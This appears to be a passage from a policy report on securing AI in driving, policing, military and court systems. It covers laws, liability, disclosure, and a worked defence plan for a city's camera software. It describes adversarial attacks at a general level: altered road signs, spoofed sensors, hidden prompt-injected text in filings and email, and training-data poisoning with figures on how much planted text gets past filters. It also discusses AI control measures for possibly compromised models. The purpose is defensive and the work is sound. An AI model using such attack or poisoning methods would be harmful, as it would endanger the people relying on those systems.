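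One binding EU rule requires a test of whether cars read speed-limit signs correctly. Speed-assistance systems, compulsory in new cars since July 2024, must show the right limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive. The test uses ordinary roads and signs, so a system could pass and still read the 35 mph sign that McAfee altered with tape as 85.

For automated driving, governments in the same UN forum drafted a new regulation and scheduled a vote for June 2026. The draft combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. A safety case could cover manipulated signs and spoofed lidar, but the draft leaves it to the manufacturer to include these attacks and to the authority to ask about them.

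The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which include no test of resistance to attack. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and it requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The reporting requirement doesn't cover attacks that cause no crash. California goes a little further and requires driverless-car companies to certify that they follow industry standards against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands", though it's unclear whether a sticker on a sign would count as such a command.

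NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance comes closer than any other official text to addressing attacks on AI, but it has no legal force. It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and spoofed lidar and radar. Musser and colleagues note that it mentions machine learning only once and never mentions "artificial intelligence", but they think much of its advice suits AI-based systems.

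None of these rules specifically requires a test with a manipulated sign or sensor. Regulation 155 comes closest, because it requires manufacturers that consider the risk relevant to test their protections against it.

### Armed forces

Armed forces mostly set their own rules. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against an enemy who takes practical countermeasures, which would include striped trucks and dummy launchers. The directive is compulsory within the department, but it covers only weapons. Software that sorts drone footage or ranks possible targets for staff is not itself a weapon, although a strike may depend on it.

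Congress filled part of this gap in the defence authorisation law for 2026, signed in December 2025. It gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the security of all its AI, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models, and told it to develop security requirements for the companies that supply AI. These duties bind the department and, at least on paper, answer NSCAI's complaint that nobody had a uniform approach. Their effect depends on what the policy and the contracts require, because a contractor can meet a long list of computer-security controls without anyone testing whether a painted truck fools a drone's AI.

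NATO's members adopted principles for military AI in 2021. The reliability principle commits them to testing the safety, security and robustness of each system for its intended use throughout its life. This commitment is political and not legally binding. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, and its staff must follow the directive part. Outsiders seldom see the test results in either case.

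### Police forces and courts

For police outside the EU, most of the relevant documents are guidance. An exception is a White House memorandum of April 2025, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and keep people in charge of it. A companion memorandum covers buying AI. The FBI has to comply, but town police departments and the courts do not. US police forces that use the FBI's criminal records must follow the FBI's security policy, which is strict about who can see the data and so protects a watchlist better than it protects the cameras.

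*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, examines the documents that guide policing AI, including those from Interpol and Britain's College of Policing. It finds four shared concerns: accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Resistance to attack is not among them, although at least one of the documents, the EU AI Act, covers it in Article 15. This suggests that a police force could work through the usual headings without considering who might want to fool the system.

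Their main argument concerns general-purpose models, which can attempt any task that someone can describe in words. Developers of older, narrow tools had to define a right answer in order to build them, so a buyer could ask how often the tool was wrong. An incident summary has no single right answer, and every sentence in it can be true while the whole misleads. Relins and Birks conclude that two popular safeguards break down:

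- Expert evaluation needs agreed criteria and past findings, and for most police uses of these models there are none.
- Human review works for a match score, because the officer adds knowledge the software lacks. To check a long summary properly, he has to redo the work the software was meant to save him.

An attacker benefits from both failures, as CNJ's warning about distorted summaries illustrates. But the second claim is too strong, because checking a summary can take less time than writing one. A clerk can notice a missing argument by comparing the appeal's headings with the summary, without analysing the appeal.

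Relins and Birks are more convincing on "high stakes". A supervisor may use a summary of an incident report, which looks like routine paperwork, to decide whether a child needs protection. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a tool sold for paperwork may fall outside Article 15 even when its output informs such decisions. They want forces to stop using these models in operations until better evidence exists.

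Courts have moved faster on hidden text, probably because they have encountered it. CNJ's Resolution 615 of 2025 binds most Brazilian courts and requires them to classify their AI systems by risk and keep people in charge of decisions. In England and Wales, guidance for judges, revised in October 2025, warns about text that a computer can read but a person can't see. The guidance isn't binding, and judges still need software to find the text.

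### General guidance on AI security

NIST's documents are voluntary for private companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists security as a quality of trustworthy AI, and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes the attacks. Musser and colleagues complained in 2023 that official US guidance was vague and rarely discussed concrete risks or countermeasures. NIST has since become more specific. In 2025 it began adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, and in December it published a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI systems. The work on controls may matter most because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so advice added to it can become mandatory for them without a new law.

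The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Developers who follow them track where data and models came from and test systems before release, among other things. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that spring and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, and meeting it doesn't by itself prove compliance with Article 15, which depends on separate standards that the Commission has requested.

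Voluntary documents can have legal effect, because a buyer can write them into a contract and a court can use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

### Is a sticker computer misuse?

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether attacks on AI break the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and also forbids knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" that damages one. How well an attack fits depends on how it works:

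- Swapping a model for a corrupted copy while someone downloads it is a clear violation, because the attacker alters it in transit without permission.
- Poisoning a hospital's data so that patients get the wrong doses plausibly counts as transmitting harmful code.
- Teaching a public chatbot to repeat abuse is doubtful, since users were supposed to talk to it. It is hard to say when innocent input becomes malicious, or when such a system is "damaged".
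- Putting stickers on a stop sign might count, if a court accepts that stickers are code and that the car is the damaged computer.

The last argument is weak because a sign transmits nothing in the usual sense, and the car's computer works as well after passing the sign as it did before. Text hidden in an electronic filing fits the wording better, because the lawyer sends information to the court's computers. She could still argue that a slanted summary isn't damage.

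Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a company's terms of service might fill some of the gaps, since some courts treated a breach of the terms as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court limited this option in 2021 when, as Musser and colleagues explain, it held that people allowed to use a system do not commit unauthorised access merely by using its information in a way the terms forbid.

The gap matters less than it seems, because other criminal laws fit these attacks better. The workshop report suggests charging someone with endangerment if their sticker causes injuries, and using wire fraud law if an attack causes financial loss. For the same reason, it advises against creating a new offence of "AI hacking", which could easily cover harmless behaviour.

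Under English law, it has been an offence since 1991 to interfere with a traffic sign where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. A sticker that looks like graffiti may not seem dangerous to a passer-by, but the court must also consider what the accused knew, such as that the sticker was designed to fool cars.

Judges used the courts' own rules to punish people who hid text in court filings, so uncertainty about hacking law has not protected them. Legislators in places such as Florida and England wrote separate offences to stop people from hiding from cameras.

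### Who pays when a fooled system hurts someone?

If someone fools a drone's software and a passer-by dies, the attacker is to blame but may be unknown or unable to pay. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether the manufacturer was negligent, but in 2018 courts had no industry standard against which to judge its conduct. It was also unclear who in the supply chain had to pay, because a manufacturer might take a model from university researchers, convert it with a free toolkit and run it on a rented cloud service.

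Musser and colleagues found US law little clearer five years later. Product liability and negligence apply to AI in principle, but procedural rules and contract terms stop most cybersecurity cases before a court decides who was at fault. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims, and they expected it might one day do so over claims about a model's robustness. It did so in December 2024, when it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that a photo or video could not trick its system. The company agreed to stop making unsupported claims. Such action helps buyers, but it doesn't compensate people whom the police stop by mistake, and a supplier can avoid it by making no claims about robustness.

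The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defect causes harm, a third party's contribution to that harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence looks weak for adversarial examples, which researchers have written about for more than a decade. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

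Liability can do some of the work of a security rule. In the earlier example, a firm had no reason to buy a $500,000 measure because most of the loss from an attack would fall on other people. On the same figures, if courts make the firm pay a share s of those people's losses, it will buy the measure when

0.01 × ($10 million + s × $90 million) > $500,000,

which means when s is above about 44%. Injured road users in Europe may recover that much. Someone who spends a night in a cell after a false match probably won't, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and wrongful detention is none of these.

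### Researchers and flaws without a patch

Someone who tests a system without permission can look much like a criminal. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its lawyers to decline to prosecute good-faith security research, according to Musser and colleagues. This is a policy, not a law, so a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Many companies invite researchers to probe their products and promise not to take legal action against them.

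The law best protects people who test equipment they own. A US copyright exemption, renewed in October 2024, lets researchers break the software locks on a lawfully acquired car to study its security. Wang and colleagues didn't need the exemption because they only tested how rented and borrowed cars responded to signs. A researcher who wants to know whether a police camera can be fooled has no comparable option, because the only realistic target belongs to the police.

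Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a number so that users can check whether it affects them. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues could find only one entry about a machine-learning model in the US national database. Workshop participants disagreed about what to do when a flaw will never be fixed. One argued for more secrecy, because publication would only help attackers. Another argued that the purpose of secrecy is to give the maker time to write a patch, so if no patch is coming, users should be told about the flaw so that they can protect themselves.

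Events since then favour treating the two levels, the model and the product around it, separately. In 2025 Microsoft's Copilot assistant received a catalogue entry for a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data, and Microsoft fixed it. vLex also fixed the flaw behind the fake login page. In both cases the language model presumably remained open to injected text, but the company could change the product. The usual process works for products, but it works badly for a pattern that fools five makers' cameras, because no single company is responsible for the flaw. Each carmaker can still add a map check, so it has reason to want some warning.

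Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act does not cover cars approved under EU vehicle law or products made only for defence. Carmakers instead report to their approval authority under Regulation 155, which requires a report only once a year unless an earlier one is relevant.

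| Sector | Rule | Force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | No set test with altered signs or spoofed sensors |
| Driving | ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No pass mark; the second deals with errors, not attackers |
| Driving, US | NHTSA guidance of 2022 | Voluntary | Names altered signs but requires nothing |
| Surveillance, EU | AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing public systems | Leaves out identity checks; "appropriate" is undefined |
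| Surveillance, US | White House memorandum of 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | Leaves out state and local police |
| Military, US | Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Covers weapons, not software that sorts intelligence |
| Military, US | Defence authorisation law for 2026 | Binding on the department | Leaves the detail to policy and contracts |
| Military, NATO and UK | NATO principles; JSP 936 | Political commitment; binding within the ministry | Outsiders rarely see test results |
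| Courts, EU | AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing public systems | Leaves out plain transcription and search |
| Courts, Brazil | CNJ Resolution 615 | Binding on most courts | Outsiders cannot easily check whether defences work |
| All | NIST documents, UK code, ETSI EN 304 223 | Mostly voluntary | Nobody enforces them unless a contract or another rule does |
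| All | Criminal law | Binding | Unclear whether a sticker is computer misuse; useless if nobody notices the attack |

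## What a defence policy would need to contain

Suppose a US city wants to buy software that monitors its 400 street cameras for break-ins, fights and people carrying guns, and automatically sends the nearest patrol car. No federal rule would require the city to check first whether an outsider could fool the software. The compliance programme in Comiter's Belfer Center report is the fullest list of what such a rule should require, and it covers planning a system, building it and responding to attacks. Later, more specialised proposals fill some of its gaps.

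### Whether to buy the system at all

The city council should first decide whether the police ought to have this system and for what purposes, because a better-defended system is also harder for innocent people to resist, as Albert and colleagues warned. The council might allow alerts about break-ins and guns but rule out searches for named people and any use at demonstrations. A supplier could add face recognition in a later update, so the contract should exclude the feature instead of relying on the police not to use it. The main objection is that a vote does little to protect an unpopular minority, since the council can also vote to watch one neighbourhood more closely than the rest unless a higher law prevents it.

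Comiter's "AI suitability test" then helps the city decide how far to rely on the software. It asks five questions.

| Question | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| What value does the system add? | Patrols reach incidents that nobody has phoned in |
| How easy is an attack? | Fairly easy, since anyone can walk past a camera |
| How much damage could an attack do? | Burglars draw patrols away, or armed officers confront someone who has no gun |
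| What does the city lose without AI? | Staff cannot watch 400 cameras, so they miss most incidents |
| Is there an alternative? | The software raises an alert and a dispatcher decides whether to send a patrol |

The last answer matters most here. If the software raises 200 alerts a day and a dispatcher spends 15 seconds on each, the checks take 50 minutes of staff time a day, which is well worth spending to keep armed officers away from a man with an umbrella. The test allows this kind of compromise because its result can be anything from full automation to no AI.

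Comiter considers a social network's filter for extremist posts. At worst, an attacker makes the filter useless, which leaves the network no worse off than if it had none, and no other method could handle so many posts. AI therefore suits the task even though attackers can fool it. The city's software is different because, if fooled, it could send armed officers to the wrong person, which is worse than having no system.

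The test has a weakness, because the department that wants the software will probably answer the questions. Comiter admits that the value of a system is subjective, and wants officials to be able to justify their answers to an auditor. He suggests that regulators treat an organisation more leniently after an attack if it carried out the test in good faith. This would give organisations a reason to do the test, but some may only do the paperwork. He would also apply the test to existing systems, and take some of the most vulnerable offline until their owners had fixed them.

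### Who might attack, and how

Herpig calls accurate threat modelling a key requirement for AI in high-stakes decisions. Without a written threat model, a supplier can test its product only against the attack it resists best and call it secure. Fatima recommends MITRE's ATLAS catalogue as a starting point.

To rank the possible attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest borrowing DREAD, a method that software engineers use. It scores each attack for damage, reliability, ease of carrying it out, the number of people affected, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The city might use scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

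| Attack | Damage | Reliability | Ease | People affected | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage a fight to draw patrols away | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Break into the supplier's computers and corrupt the model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Wear patterned clothing during a break-in | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The staged fight comes first, although it involves no machine learning and would also fool a human dispatcher. A team that tested only adversarial patterns would have missed it. The city can prepare for it by always keeping one patrol in reserve.

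The scores are guesses, and adding them up treats every column as equally important. An attack that could kill someone but scores 1 on everything else would total 7, less than the patterned clothing. The city should look at the most damaging attacks separately, whatever their totals.

### Protecting the data and the model

Comiter wants organisations to ask how an enemy could have manipulated their training data, whether the enemy knows about its collection, who prepared it, and what is wrong with it or missing from it. Suppose the city's supplier wants to retrain the model every month on the dispatchers' decisions. A gang that knew this could stage harmless scuffles at one corner so that dispatchers reject dozens of alerts and the retrained model learns to ignore fights there. The city could have someone review a sample of the decisions before each retraining. It could also reject any new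 model that does worse than the old one on a fixed set of videos from every district.

He would also stop organisations from sharing the data behind critical systems unless they had a good reason. The objection is that a city training a model only on its own footage would pay more and probably get a worse model.

The finished model needs protection too. Comiter complains that organisations guard passwords carefully but treat models as ordinary files. He recommends encrypting models and keeping technical details secret. The risk of theft also depends on where the model runs. If each camera runs its own copy, the city sends less video over its network, but a thief can get the model by taking a camera off its pole.

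Filtering the training data gives only limited protection, as a calculation by Banerjee and Aarne shows for large language models. The 250 planted documents in Anthropic's experiments held about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, or roughly 287,000 in all. If a filter removes 99.9% of planted text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens.

That is only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, though every real filter removes some.

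Banerjee and Aarne therefore want organisations to plan for the possibility that a model is already compromised, an approach known as AI control. Staff monitor what the model does, give it narrow tasks and isolate it from other systems. The city's software could be allowed to raise alerts but not to edit police records or change its own settings. This would limit the damage from a corrupted model, but the model could still fail to report a break-in.

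### Noticing an attack in preparation

Ordinary intrusion detection can show that someone has copied a dataset, but an attacker who only probes a system is harder to notice. Comiter gives the example of a user who sends the same picture to a content filter 100 times. The user could be a developer running tests or an attacker looking for a version that gets through. Similarly, someone testing a surveillance system might climb the same fence on six nights and leave each time before the patrol arrives. A list of unexplained alerts by location would reveal the pattern. Teenagers taking a short cut could produce the same pattern, so it should prompt a closer look rather than an arrest.

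He also wants operators to keep maps of which systems share data or models. If another city discovered that the supplier's model had been tampered with, a map would show at once whether this city used the same one.

### Testing whether the patrol arrives

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, propose compulsory testing for high-risk AI. A one-pixel attack alters a single point in a digital picture. In most of the 32 studies they reviewed, researchers tested the attack on very small images. In a real camera, blur, noise and compression can easily make it fail.

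A defence policy would need to match its tests to the way people use a system. Software that analyses medical images in the cloud should resist digital changes to those images, because an attacker could make them. Testers should also try physical attacks on camera systems. If only a digital attack with no credible real-world form could exploit a weakness, the supplier would not automatically be liable for it.

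This exemption is sensible, and it would stop regulators from making the city's supplier defend against single-pixel changes to street video. But whether it should apply depends on how the system receives its video. If the city later lets shopkeepers upload their own recordings, the exemption should lapse, because anyone who uploads one can alter any pixel in it.

The city should test the whole procedure, not just the model. An independent team could stage 50 break-ins in ordinary clothes and 50 in disguise, without warning the dispatchers, and count how often a patrol arrives in time. If it arrives for 30 of the 50 disguised intruders, the true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. The test is crude, but it measures what residents care about. The main drawback is that it takes patrols away from real calls, and officers who don't know about it may hurt a volunteer. A safer version would stop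 at the dispatcher's decision, before a patrol is sent.

For developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises. Intelligence staff would try to break into a company's systems, while specialist firms with some access would try to corrupt a model. The work is divided because few people are expert in both. The firms would attack copies, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The attackers would start with every advantage and lose some in each round, which would show how much protection a developer needs. The city could use the same method by first giving its testers the model and a map of the cameras, then only what any resident could learn.

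The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise in 1997. Attackers from the National Security Agency used only publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses, which led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. That result supports realistic exercises in general, but it is weaker evidence that they would expose backdoors, which testers may be unable to find even when they know one exists.

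### What the contract should say

Comiter would make compliance a condition of selling AI to government. The city's contract could require the supplier to list the attacks it has tested the model against, allow independent tests, report any compromise and keep the previous version in case the city has to go back to it.

Cities can share the cost of these terms. A $500,000 independent test is disproportionate for one city, but if 50 cities that use the same software split the bill, each would pay $10,000. Strict terms also favour large suppliers, who can afford the paperwork. Fatima suggests programmes to help smaller companies secure their systems, which would reduce this problem without lowering the standard.

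### Logs that an investigator can use

Siva Kumar and colleagues observed in 2018 that developers did not build AI systems with investigations in mind. They recommended suitable logs, warnings of a possible attack and a response plan. For each alert, the city should record the video, the model's version and score, the dispatcher's decision and what the patrol found. It should also keep a random sample of video that produced no alert, in case the software missed someone.

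The logs raise a privacy objection because they would themselves be a record of people's movements. The city could delete the video after 30 days and keep the scores and model versions for longer. Investigators who learned of an attack in the third month would then have the scores and model versions but not the video.

### Reporting attacks

Morshed and colleagues want organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours. They also want a public register of model flaws and legal protection for researchers who disclose them responsibly. A 2022 US law sets the same deadline for operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but industry groups objected to the scope of the detailed rule, and the administration delayed the rule until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

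A deadline of this kind normally runs from the discovery of an incident, so an organisation that doesn't look for attacks never has to report any. The policy must therefore also require organisations to keep logs. It must define an incident too. The city shouldn't report every break-in the software misses, but it should report any case in which someone appears to have fooled the software on purpose, even if nobody touched a computer.

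Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary sharing through a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings. Companies might worry that discussing attacks with competitors would break competition law, so the government would have to assure them that these discussions are legal. The US government already plans a centre for sectors that use AI, but Banerjee and Aarne want it to include the companies that develop the most advanced models. In February 2026 officials were still developing the centre and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do among themselves, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

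The lack of legal protection remains the main obstacle to sharing information about threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council where government and industry can discuss threats, but without the liability protection that members of its predecessor had. In November 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire the next month, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

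Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes another US scheme, Gold Eagle, which collects flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software and helps suppliers fix them. The scheme does not seem designed for attacks such as a jacket that hides its wearer from a camera, since no supplier can simply patch that weakness.

### Working without the software

Comiter would require a plan for each likely attack. He cites Facebook's response to the 2019 mass shooting in New Zealand. The company's software automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million uploaded copies of a video, and the company had to use other methods for the remaining 300,000. A city that suspects an attack might return to the previous model, assign more staff to the cameras or turn the software off.

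The last option works only if people can still do the job. The city could turn the software off for one evening a month and compare response times. If it has dismissed half its dispatchers to pay for the software, the drill will reveal the problem before an attack does. Keeping enough dispatchers may cancel much of the saving that justified the purchase, and the city should have counted that cost in the suitability test.

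### Who pays when it fails

Morshed and colleagues proposed that suppliers, and companies that build AI into larger systems, should be liable if they fail to test or protect a high-risk system adequately. Courts would still need a standard for how much testing is enough, and Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that public comparisons of attacks and defences would help to establish one.

In the city's case, the supplier should pay if it skipped a promised test, and the city should pay if it ignored a warning or let the software send patrols without a dispatcher. An injured resident should be able to claim from the city first, leaving the city to recover the money from the supplier.

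Liability can conflict with reporting, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to report a failure. The law could stop claimants from using a report as evidence but let them sue over the failure it describes. Companies might still hesitate, since a report would help claimants find other evidence.

### Compulsory or voluntary?

The three main proposals disagree about how much to require.

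| | Comiter | Banerjee and Aarne | Morshed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Government, its suppliers and dangerous private uses | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI |
| Security measures | Compulsory, with waivers for government uses where an attack would have no effect | Voluntary NIST standards | Compulsory testing |
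| Government exercises | Not a main part | Voluntary at first, possibly compulsory for some developers by the third year | None |
| Incidents | A prepared response plan | A sharing centre with legal protection | Reports within 72 hours |
| Liability | Possible leniency after a good-faith effort | No proposal | For suppliers that test too little |

Banerjee and Aarne's voluntary standards would have three levels. The first should stop a group of about ten experienced people with $1 million, the second a group of about 100 people with $10 million, and the third a state that commits 1,000 people and close to $1 billion over several years. The third level would require technology that does not yet exist. The standards would exclude less advanced models to spare smaller developers the cost, so they would not cover the city's camera software.

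They also want three government research programmes, on finding corrupted models, securing the computers used for training, and safely using models that nobody can fully trust. Comiter would require every publicly funded AI research project to describe the vulnerabilities it introduces. Research will not protect the city this year, but it is the only part of the policy that can make backdoors easier to find.

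Voluntary standards suit a defence ministry better than the city's residents, because the ministry can insist on protection for itself, while the residents did not choose the software. Fatima warns that excessive precaution could hold back useful systems. This is a good argument against a compulsory robustness score, because nobody knows what score would make a street camera safe, but a much weaker one against compulsory logs, tests and incident reports. A law could require these for high-risk public uses and let the supplier choose the technical defence.

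### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Comiter proposes showing a system's data and methods to a trusted auditor instead of publishing them. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of government exercises and sharing only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Both proposals would keep useful information from attackers, but also from defence lawyers, journalists and independent researchers.

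Secrecy may protect a model less than it seems to, since RAND's test model failed almost as badly against an attacker who knew nothing about it as against one who did. Hiding a model from auditors can even reduce security. Banerjee and Aarne say that auditors who can only try inputs are unlikely to find a backdoor, while those who can examine the model's internals often do better.

The city could publish what the software is for, how often it is wrong, how many patrols it sends to each district and whether it passed its last test. An independent auditor would get the model and training data under a duty of confidentiality, and so would an expert for a defendant whose arrest began with an alert. The city could keep the exact alert threshold and any unrepaired weakness secret. It should set a date for publishing each failed test, or officials could hide embarrassing results indefinitely.

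### How much is worth spending?

Nieman Watchdog gives a standard formula for the value of a security measure:

yearly benefit = p × L × s,

where p is the probability of a successful attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, and s is the share of that loss the measure prevents. The measure pays if the benefit exceeds its yearly cost. Suppose the city faces a 2% chance of an attack that would cost $20 million, and a package of defences would halve the risk. The benefit is

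2% × $20 million × 50% = $200,000 a year.

If the package costs $150,000 a year, the city should buy it. But that depends heavily on p, the number people know least about.

| Yearly probability of a successful attack | Yearly benefit | Worth $150,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | No |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | No |
| 1.5% | $150,000 | Breaks even |
| 2% | $200,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | Yes |

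Someone who agrees with Comiter that attacks are cheap and hard to notice might choose 10%, while a sceptic who has seen no confirmed attack on a police camera system might choose 0.1%. That difference can lead them to opposite conclusions even if they agree on everything else in the formula.

The break-even point makes their disagreement easier to settle. At 1.5% a year, 670 similar cities would together suffer about ten successful attacks annually. If good reporting showed only one, the sceptic would be right about this package. But if only one attack in five were reported, two reports would suggest ten attacks. This is a reason to fund reporting and random checks before more expensive defences.

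The city also has to apply the formula to each measure in turn. Suppose a second package would stop half of the attacks that get past the first. It would prevent another quarter of the original loss, or $100,000 a year, so it would not be worth $150,000, although it would have been without the first package. The formula also doesn't account for attackers who respond to a defence by switching to another method or another city.

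Security measures can also do indirect harm. For US counter-terrorism, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) lists delays for passengers whom the no-fly list wrongly identified, and 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because of the fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening. If the city lowered its alert threshold to catch disguised intruders, it might likewise send more patrols to innocent people.

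Rights fit the formula worst. If L includes only the compensation the city pays, a wrongful stop that never leads to a claim adds nothing to L. A higher figure for each wrongful stop would help, but a large enough benefit to most residents could still outweigh any harm to a few. Before comparing costs, the council should therefore set limits on what the system may do, and keep to them even if breaking them would save money.

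### What changes from sector to sector

| Sector | What the policy has to add | Who should enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A backup that acts within a second or two, without a person | Vehicle approval authorities, or NHTSA in the US |
| Surveillance | Limits on use, and tests that count false stops as well as misses | Whoever authorises or funds the police |
| Military | Plans for captured models, decoys and fast replacement | The defence ministry, with testers independent of the buyers |
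| Courts | Scans for hidden text, and access for the defence | The judiciary's own governing body |

Comiter gives the US roles to the Pentagon's AI centre, the Justice Department, the transport regulators and, for other consumer products, the FTC. He names nobody for the courts. A government department would be a poor choice because the government is a party to many cases and could influence them if it controlled the courts' software. Brazil's CNJ is a better model, since it oversees the courts from within the judiciary.

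For driving, he also wants police to respond immediately to altered signs, because people can manage at a broken traffic light but a driverless car may drive past a stop sign it cannot recognise. Officers would need training to see that graffiti might be an attack. They could not treat all graffiti as an emergency, so carmakers would need to tell them which signs were causing trouble.

National coordination is also necessary because suppliers sell the same software to many cities. The obvious US coordinator is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already works with infrastructure operators. But the White House left CISA off its AI task force, and experts say the task force could struggle to work with those operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

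### What to do even if attacks stay rare

Some parts of the policy pay for themselves even without attackers, because software also fails by accident. Suppose glare, bad updates and network faults cost the city $80,000 a year, and monthly practice without the software would halve that loss. If the practice costs $30,000 a year, it is worth doing even when p is zero, because it saves $40,000.

The same reasoning supports logs, tests of the whole procedure and a dispatcher who checks each alert, because they also help with ordinary errors. The decision on legitimacy, the suitability test and the written threat model mostly take staff time, and they can stop a city from buying something it would regret for other reasons. Scanning court filings for hidden text is cheap enough to be justified even if such text is as rare as Brazil's STJ found.

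The city has a weaker case for hardening a model against altered pictures, searching it for backdoors and running exercises with intelligence staff, because these measures help mainly against deliberate attacks. An army should pay for them anyway, because an enemy may save its attack for the start of a war.
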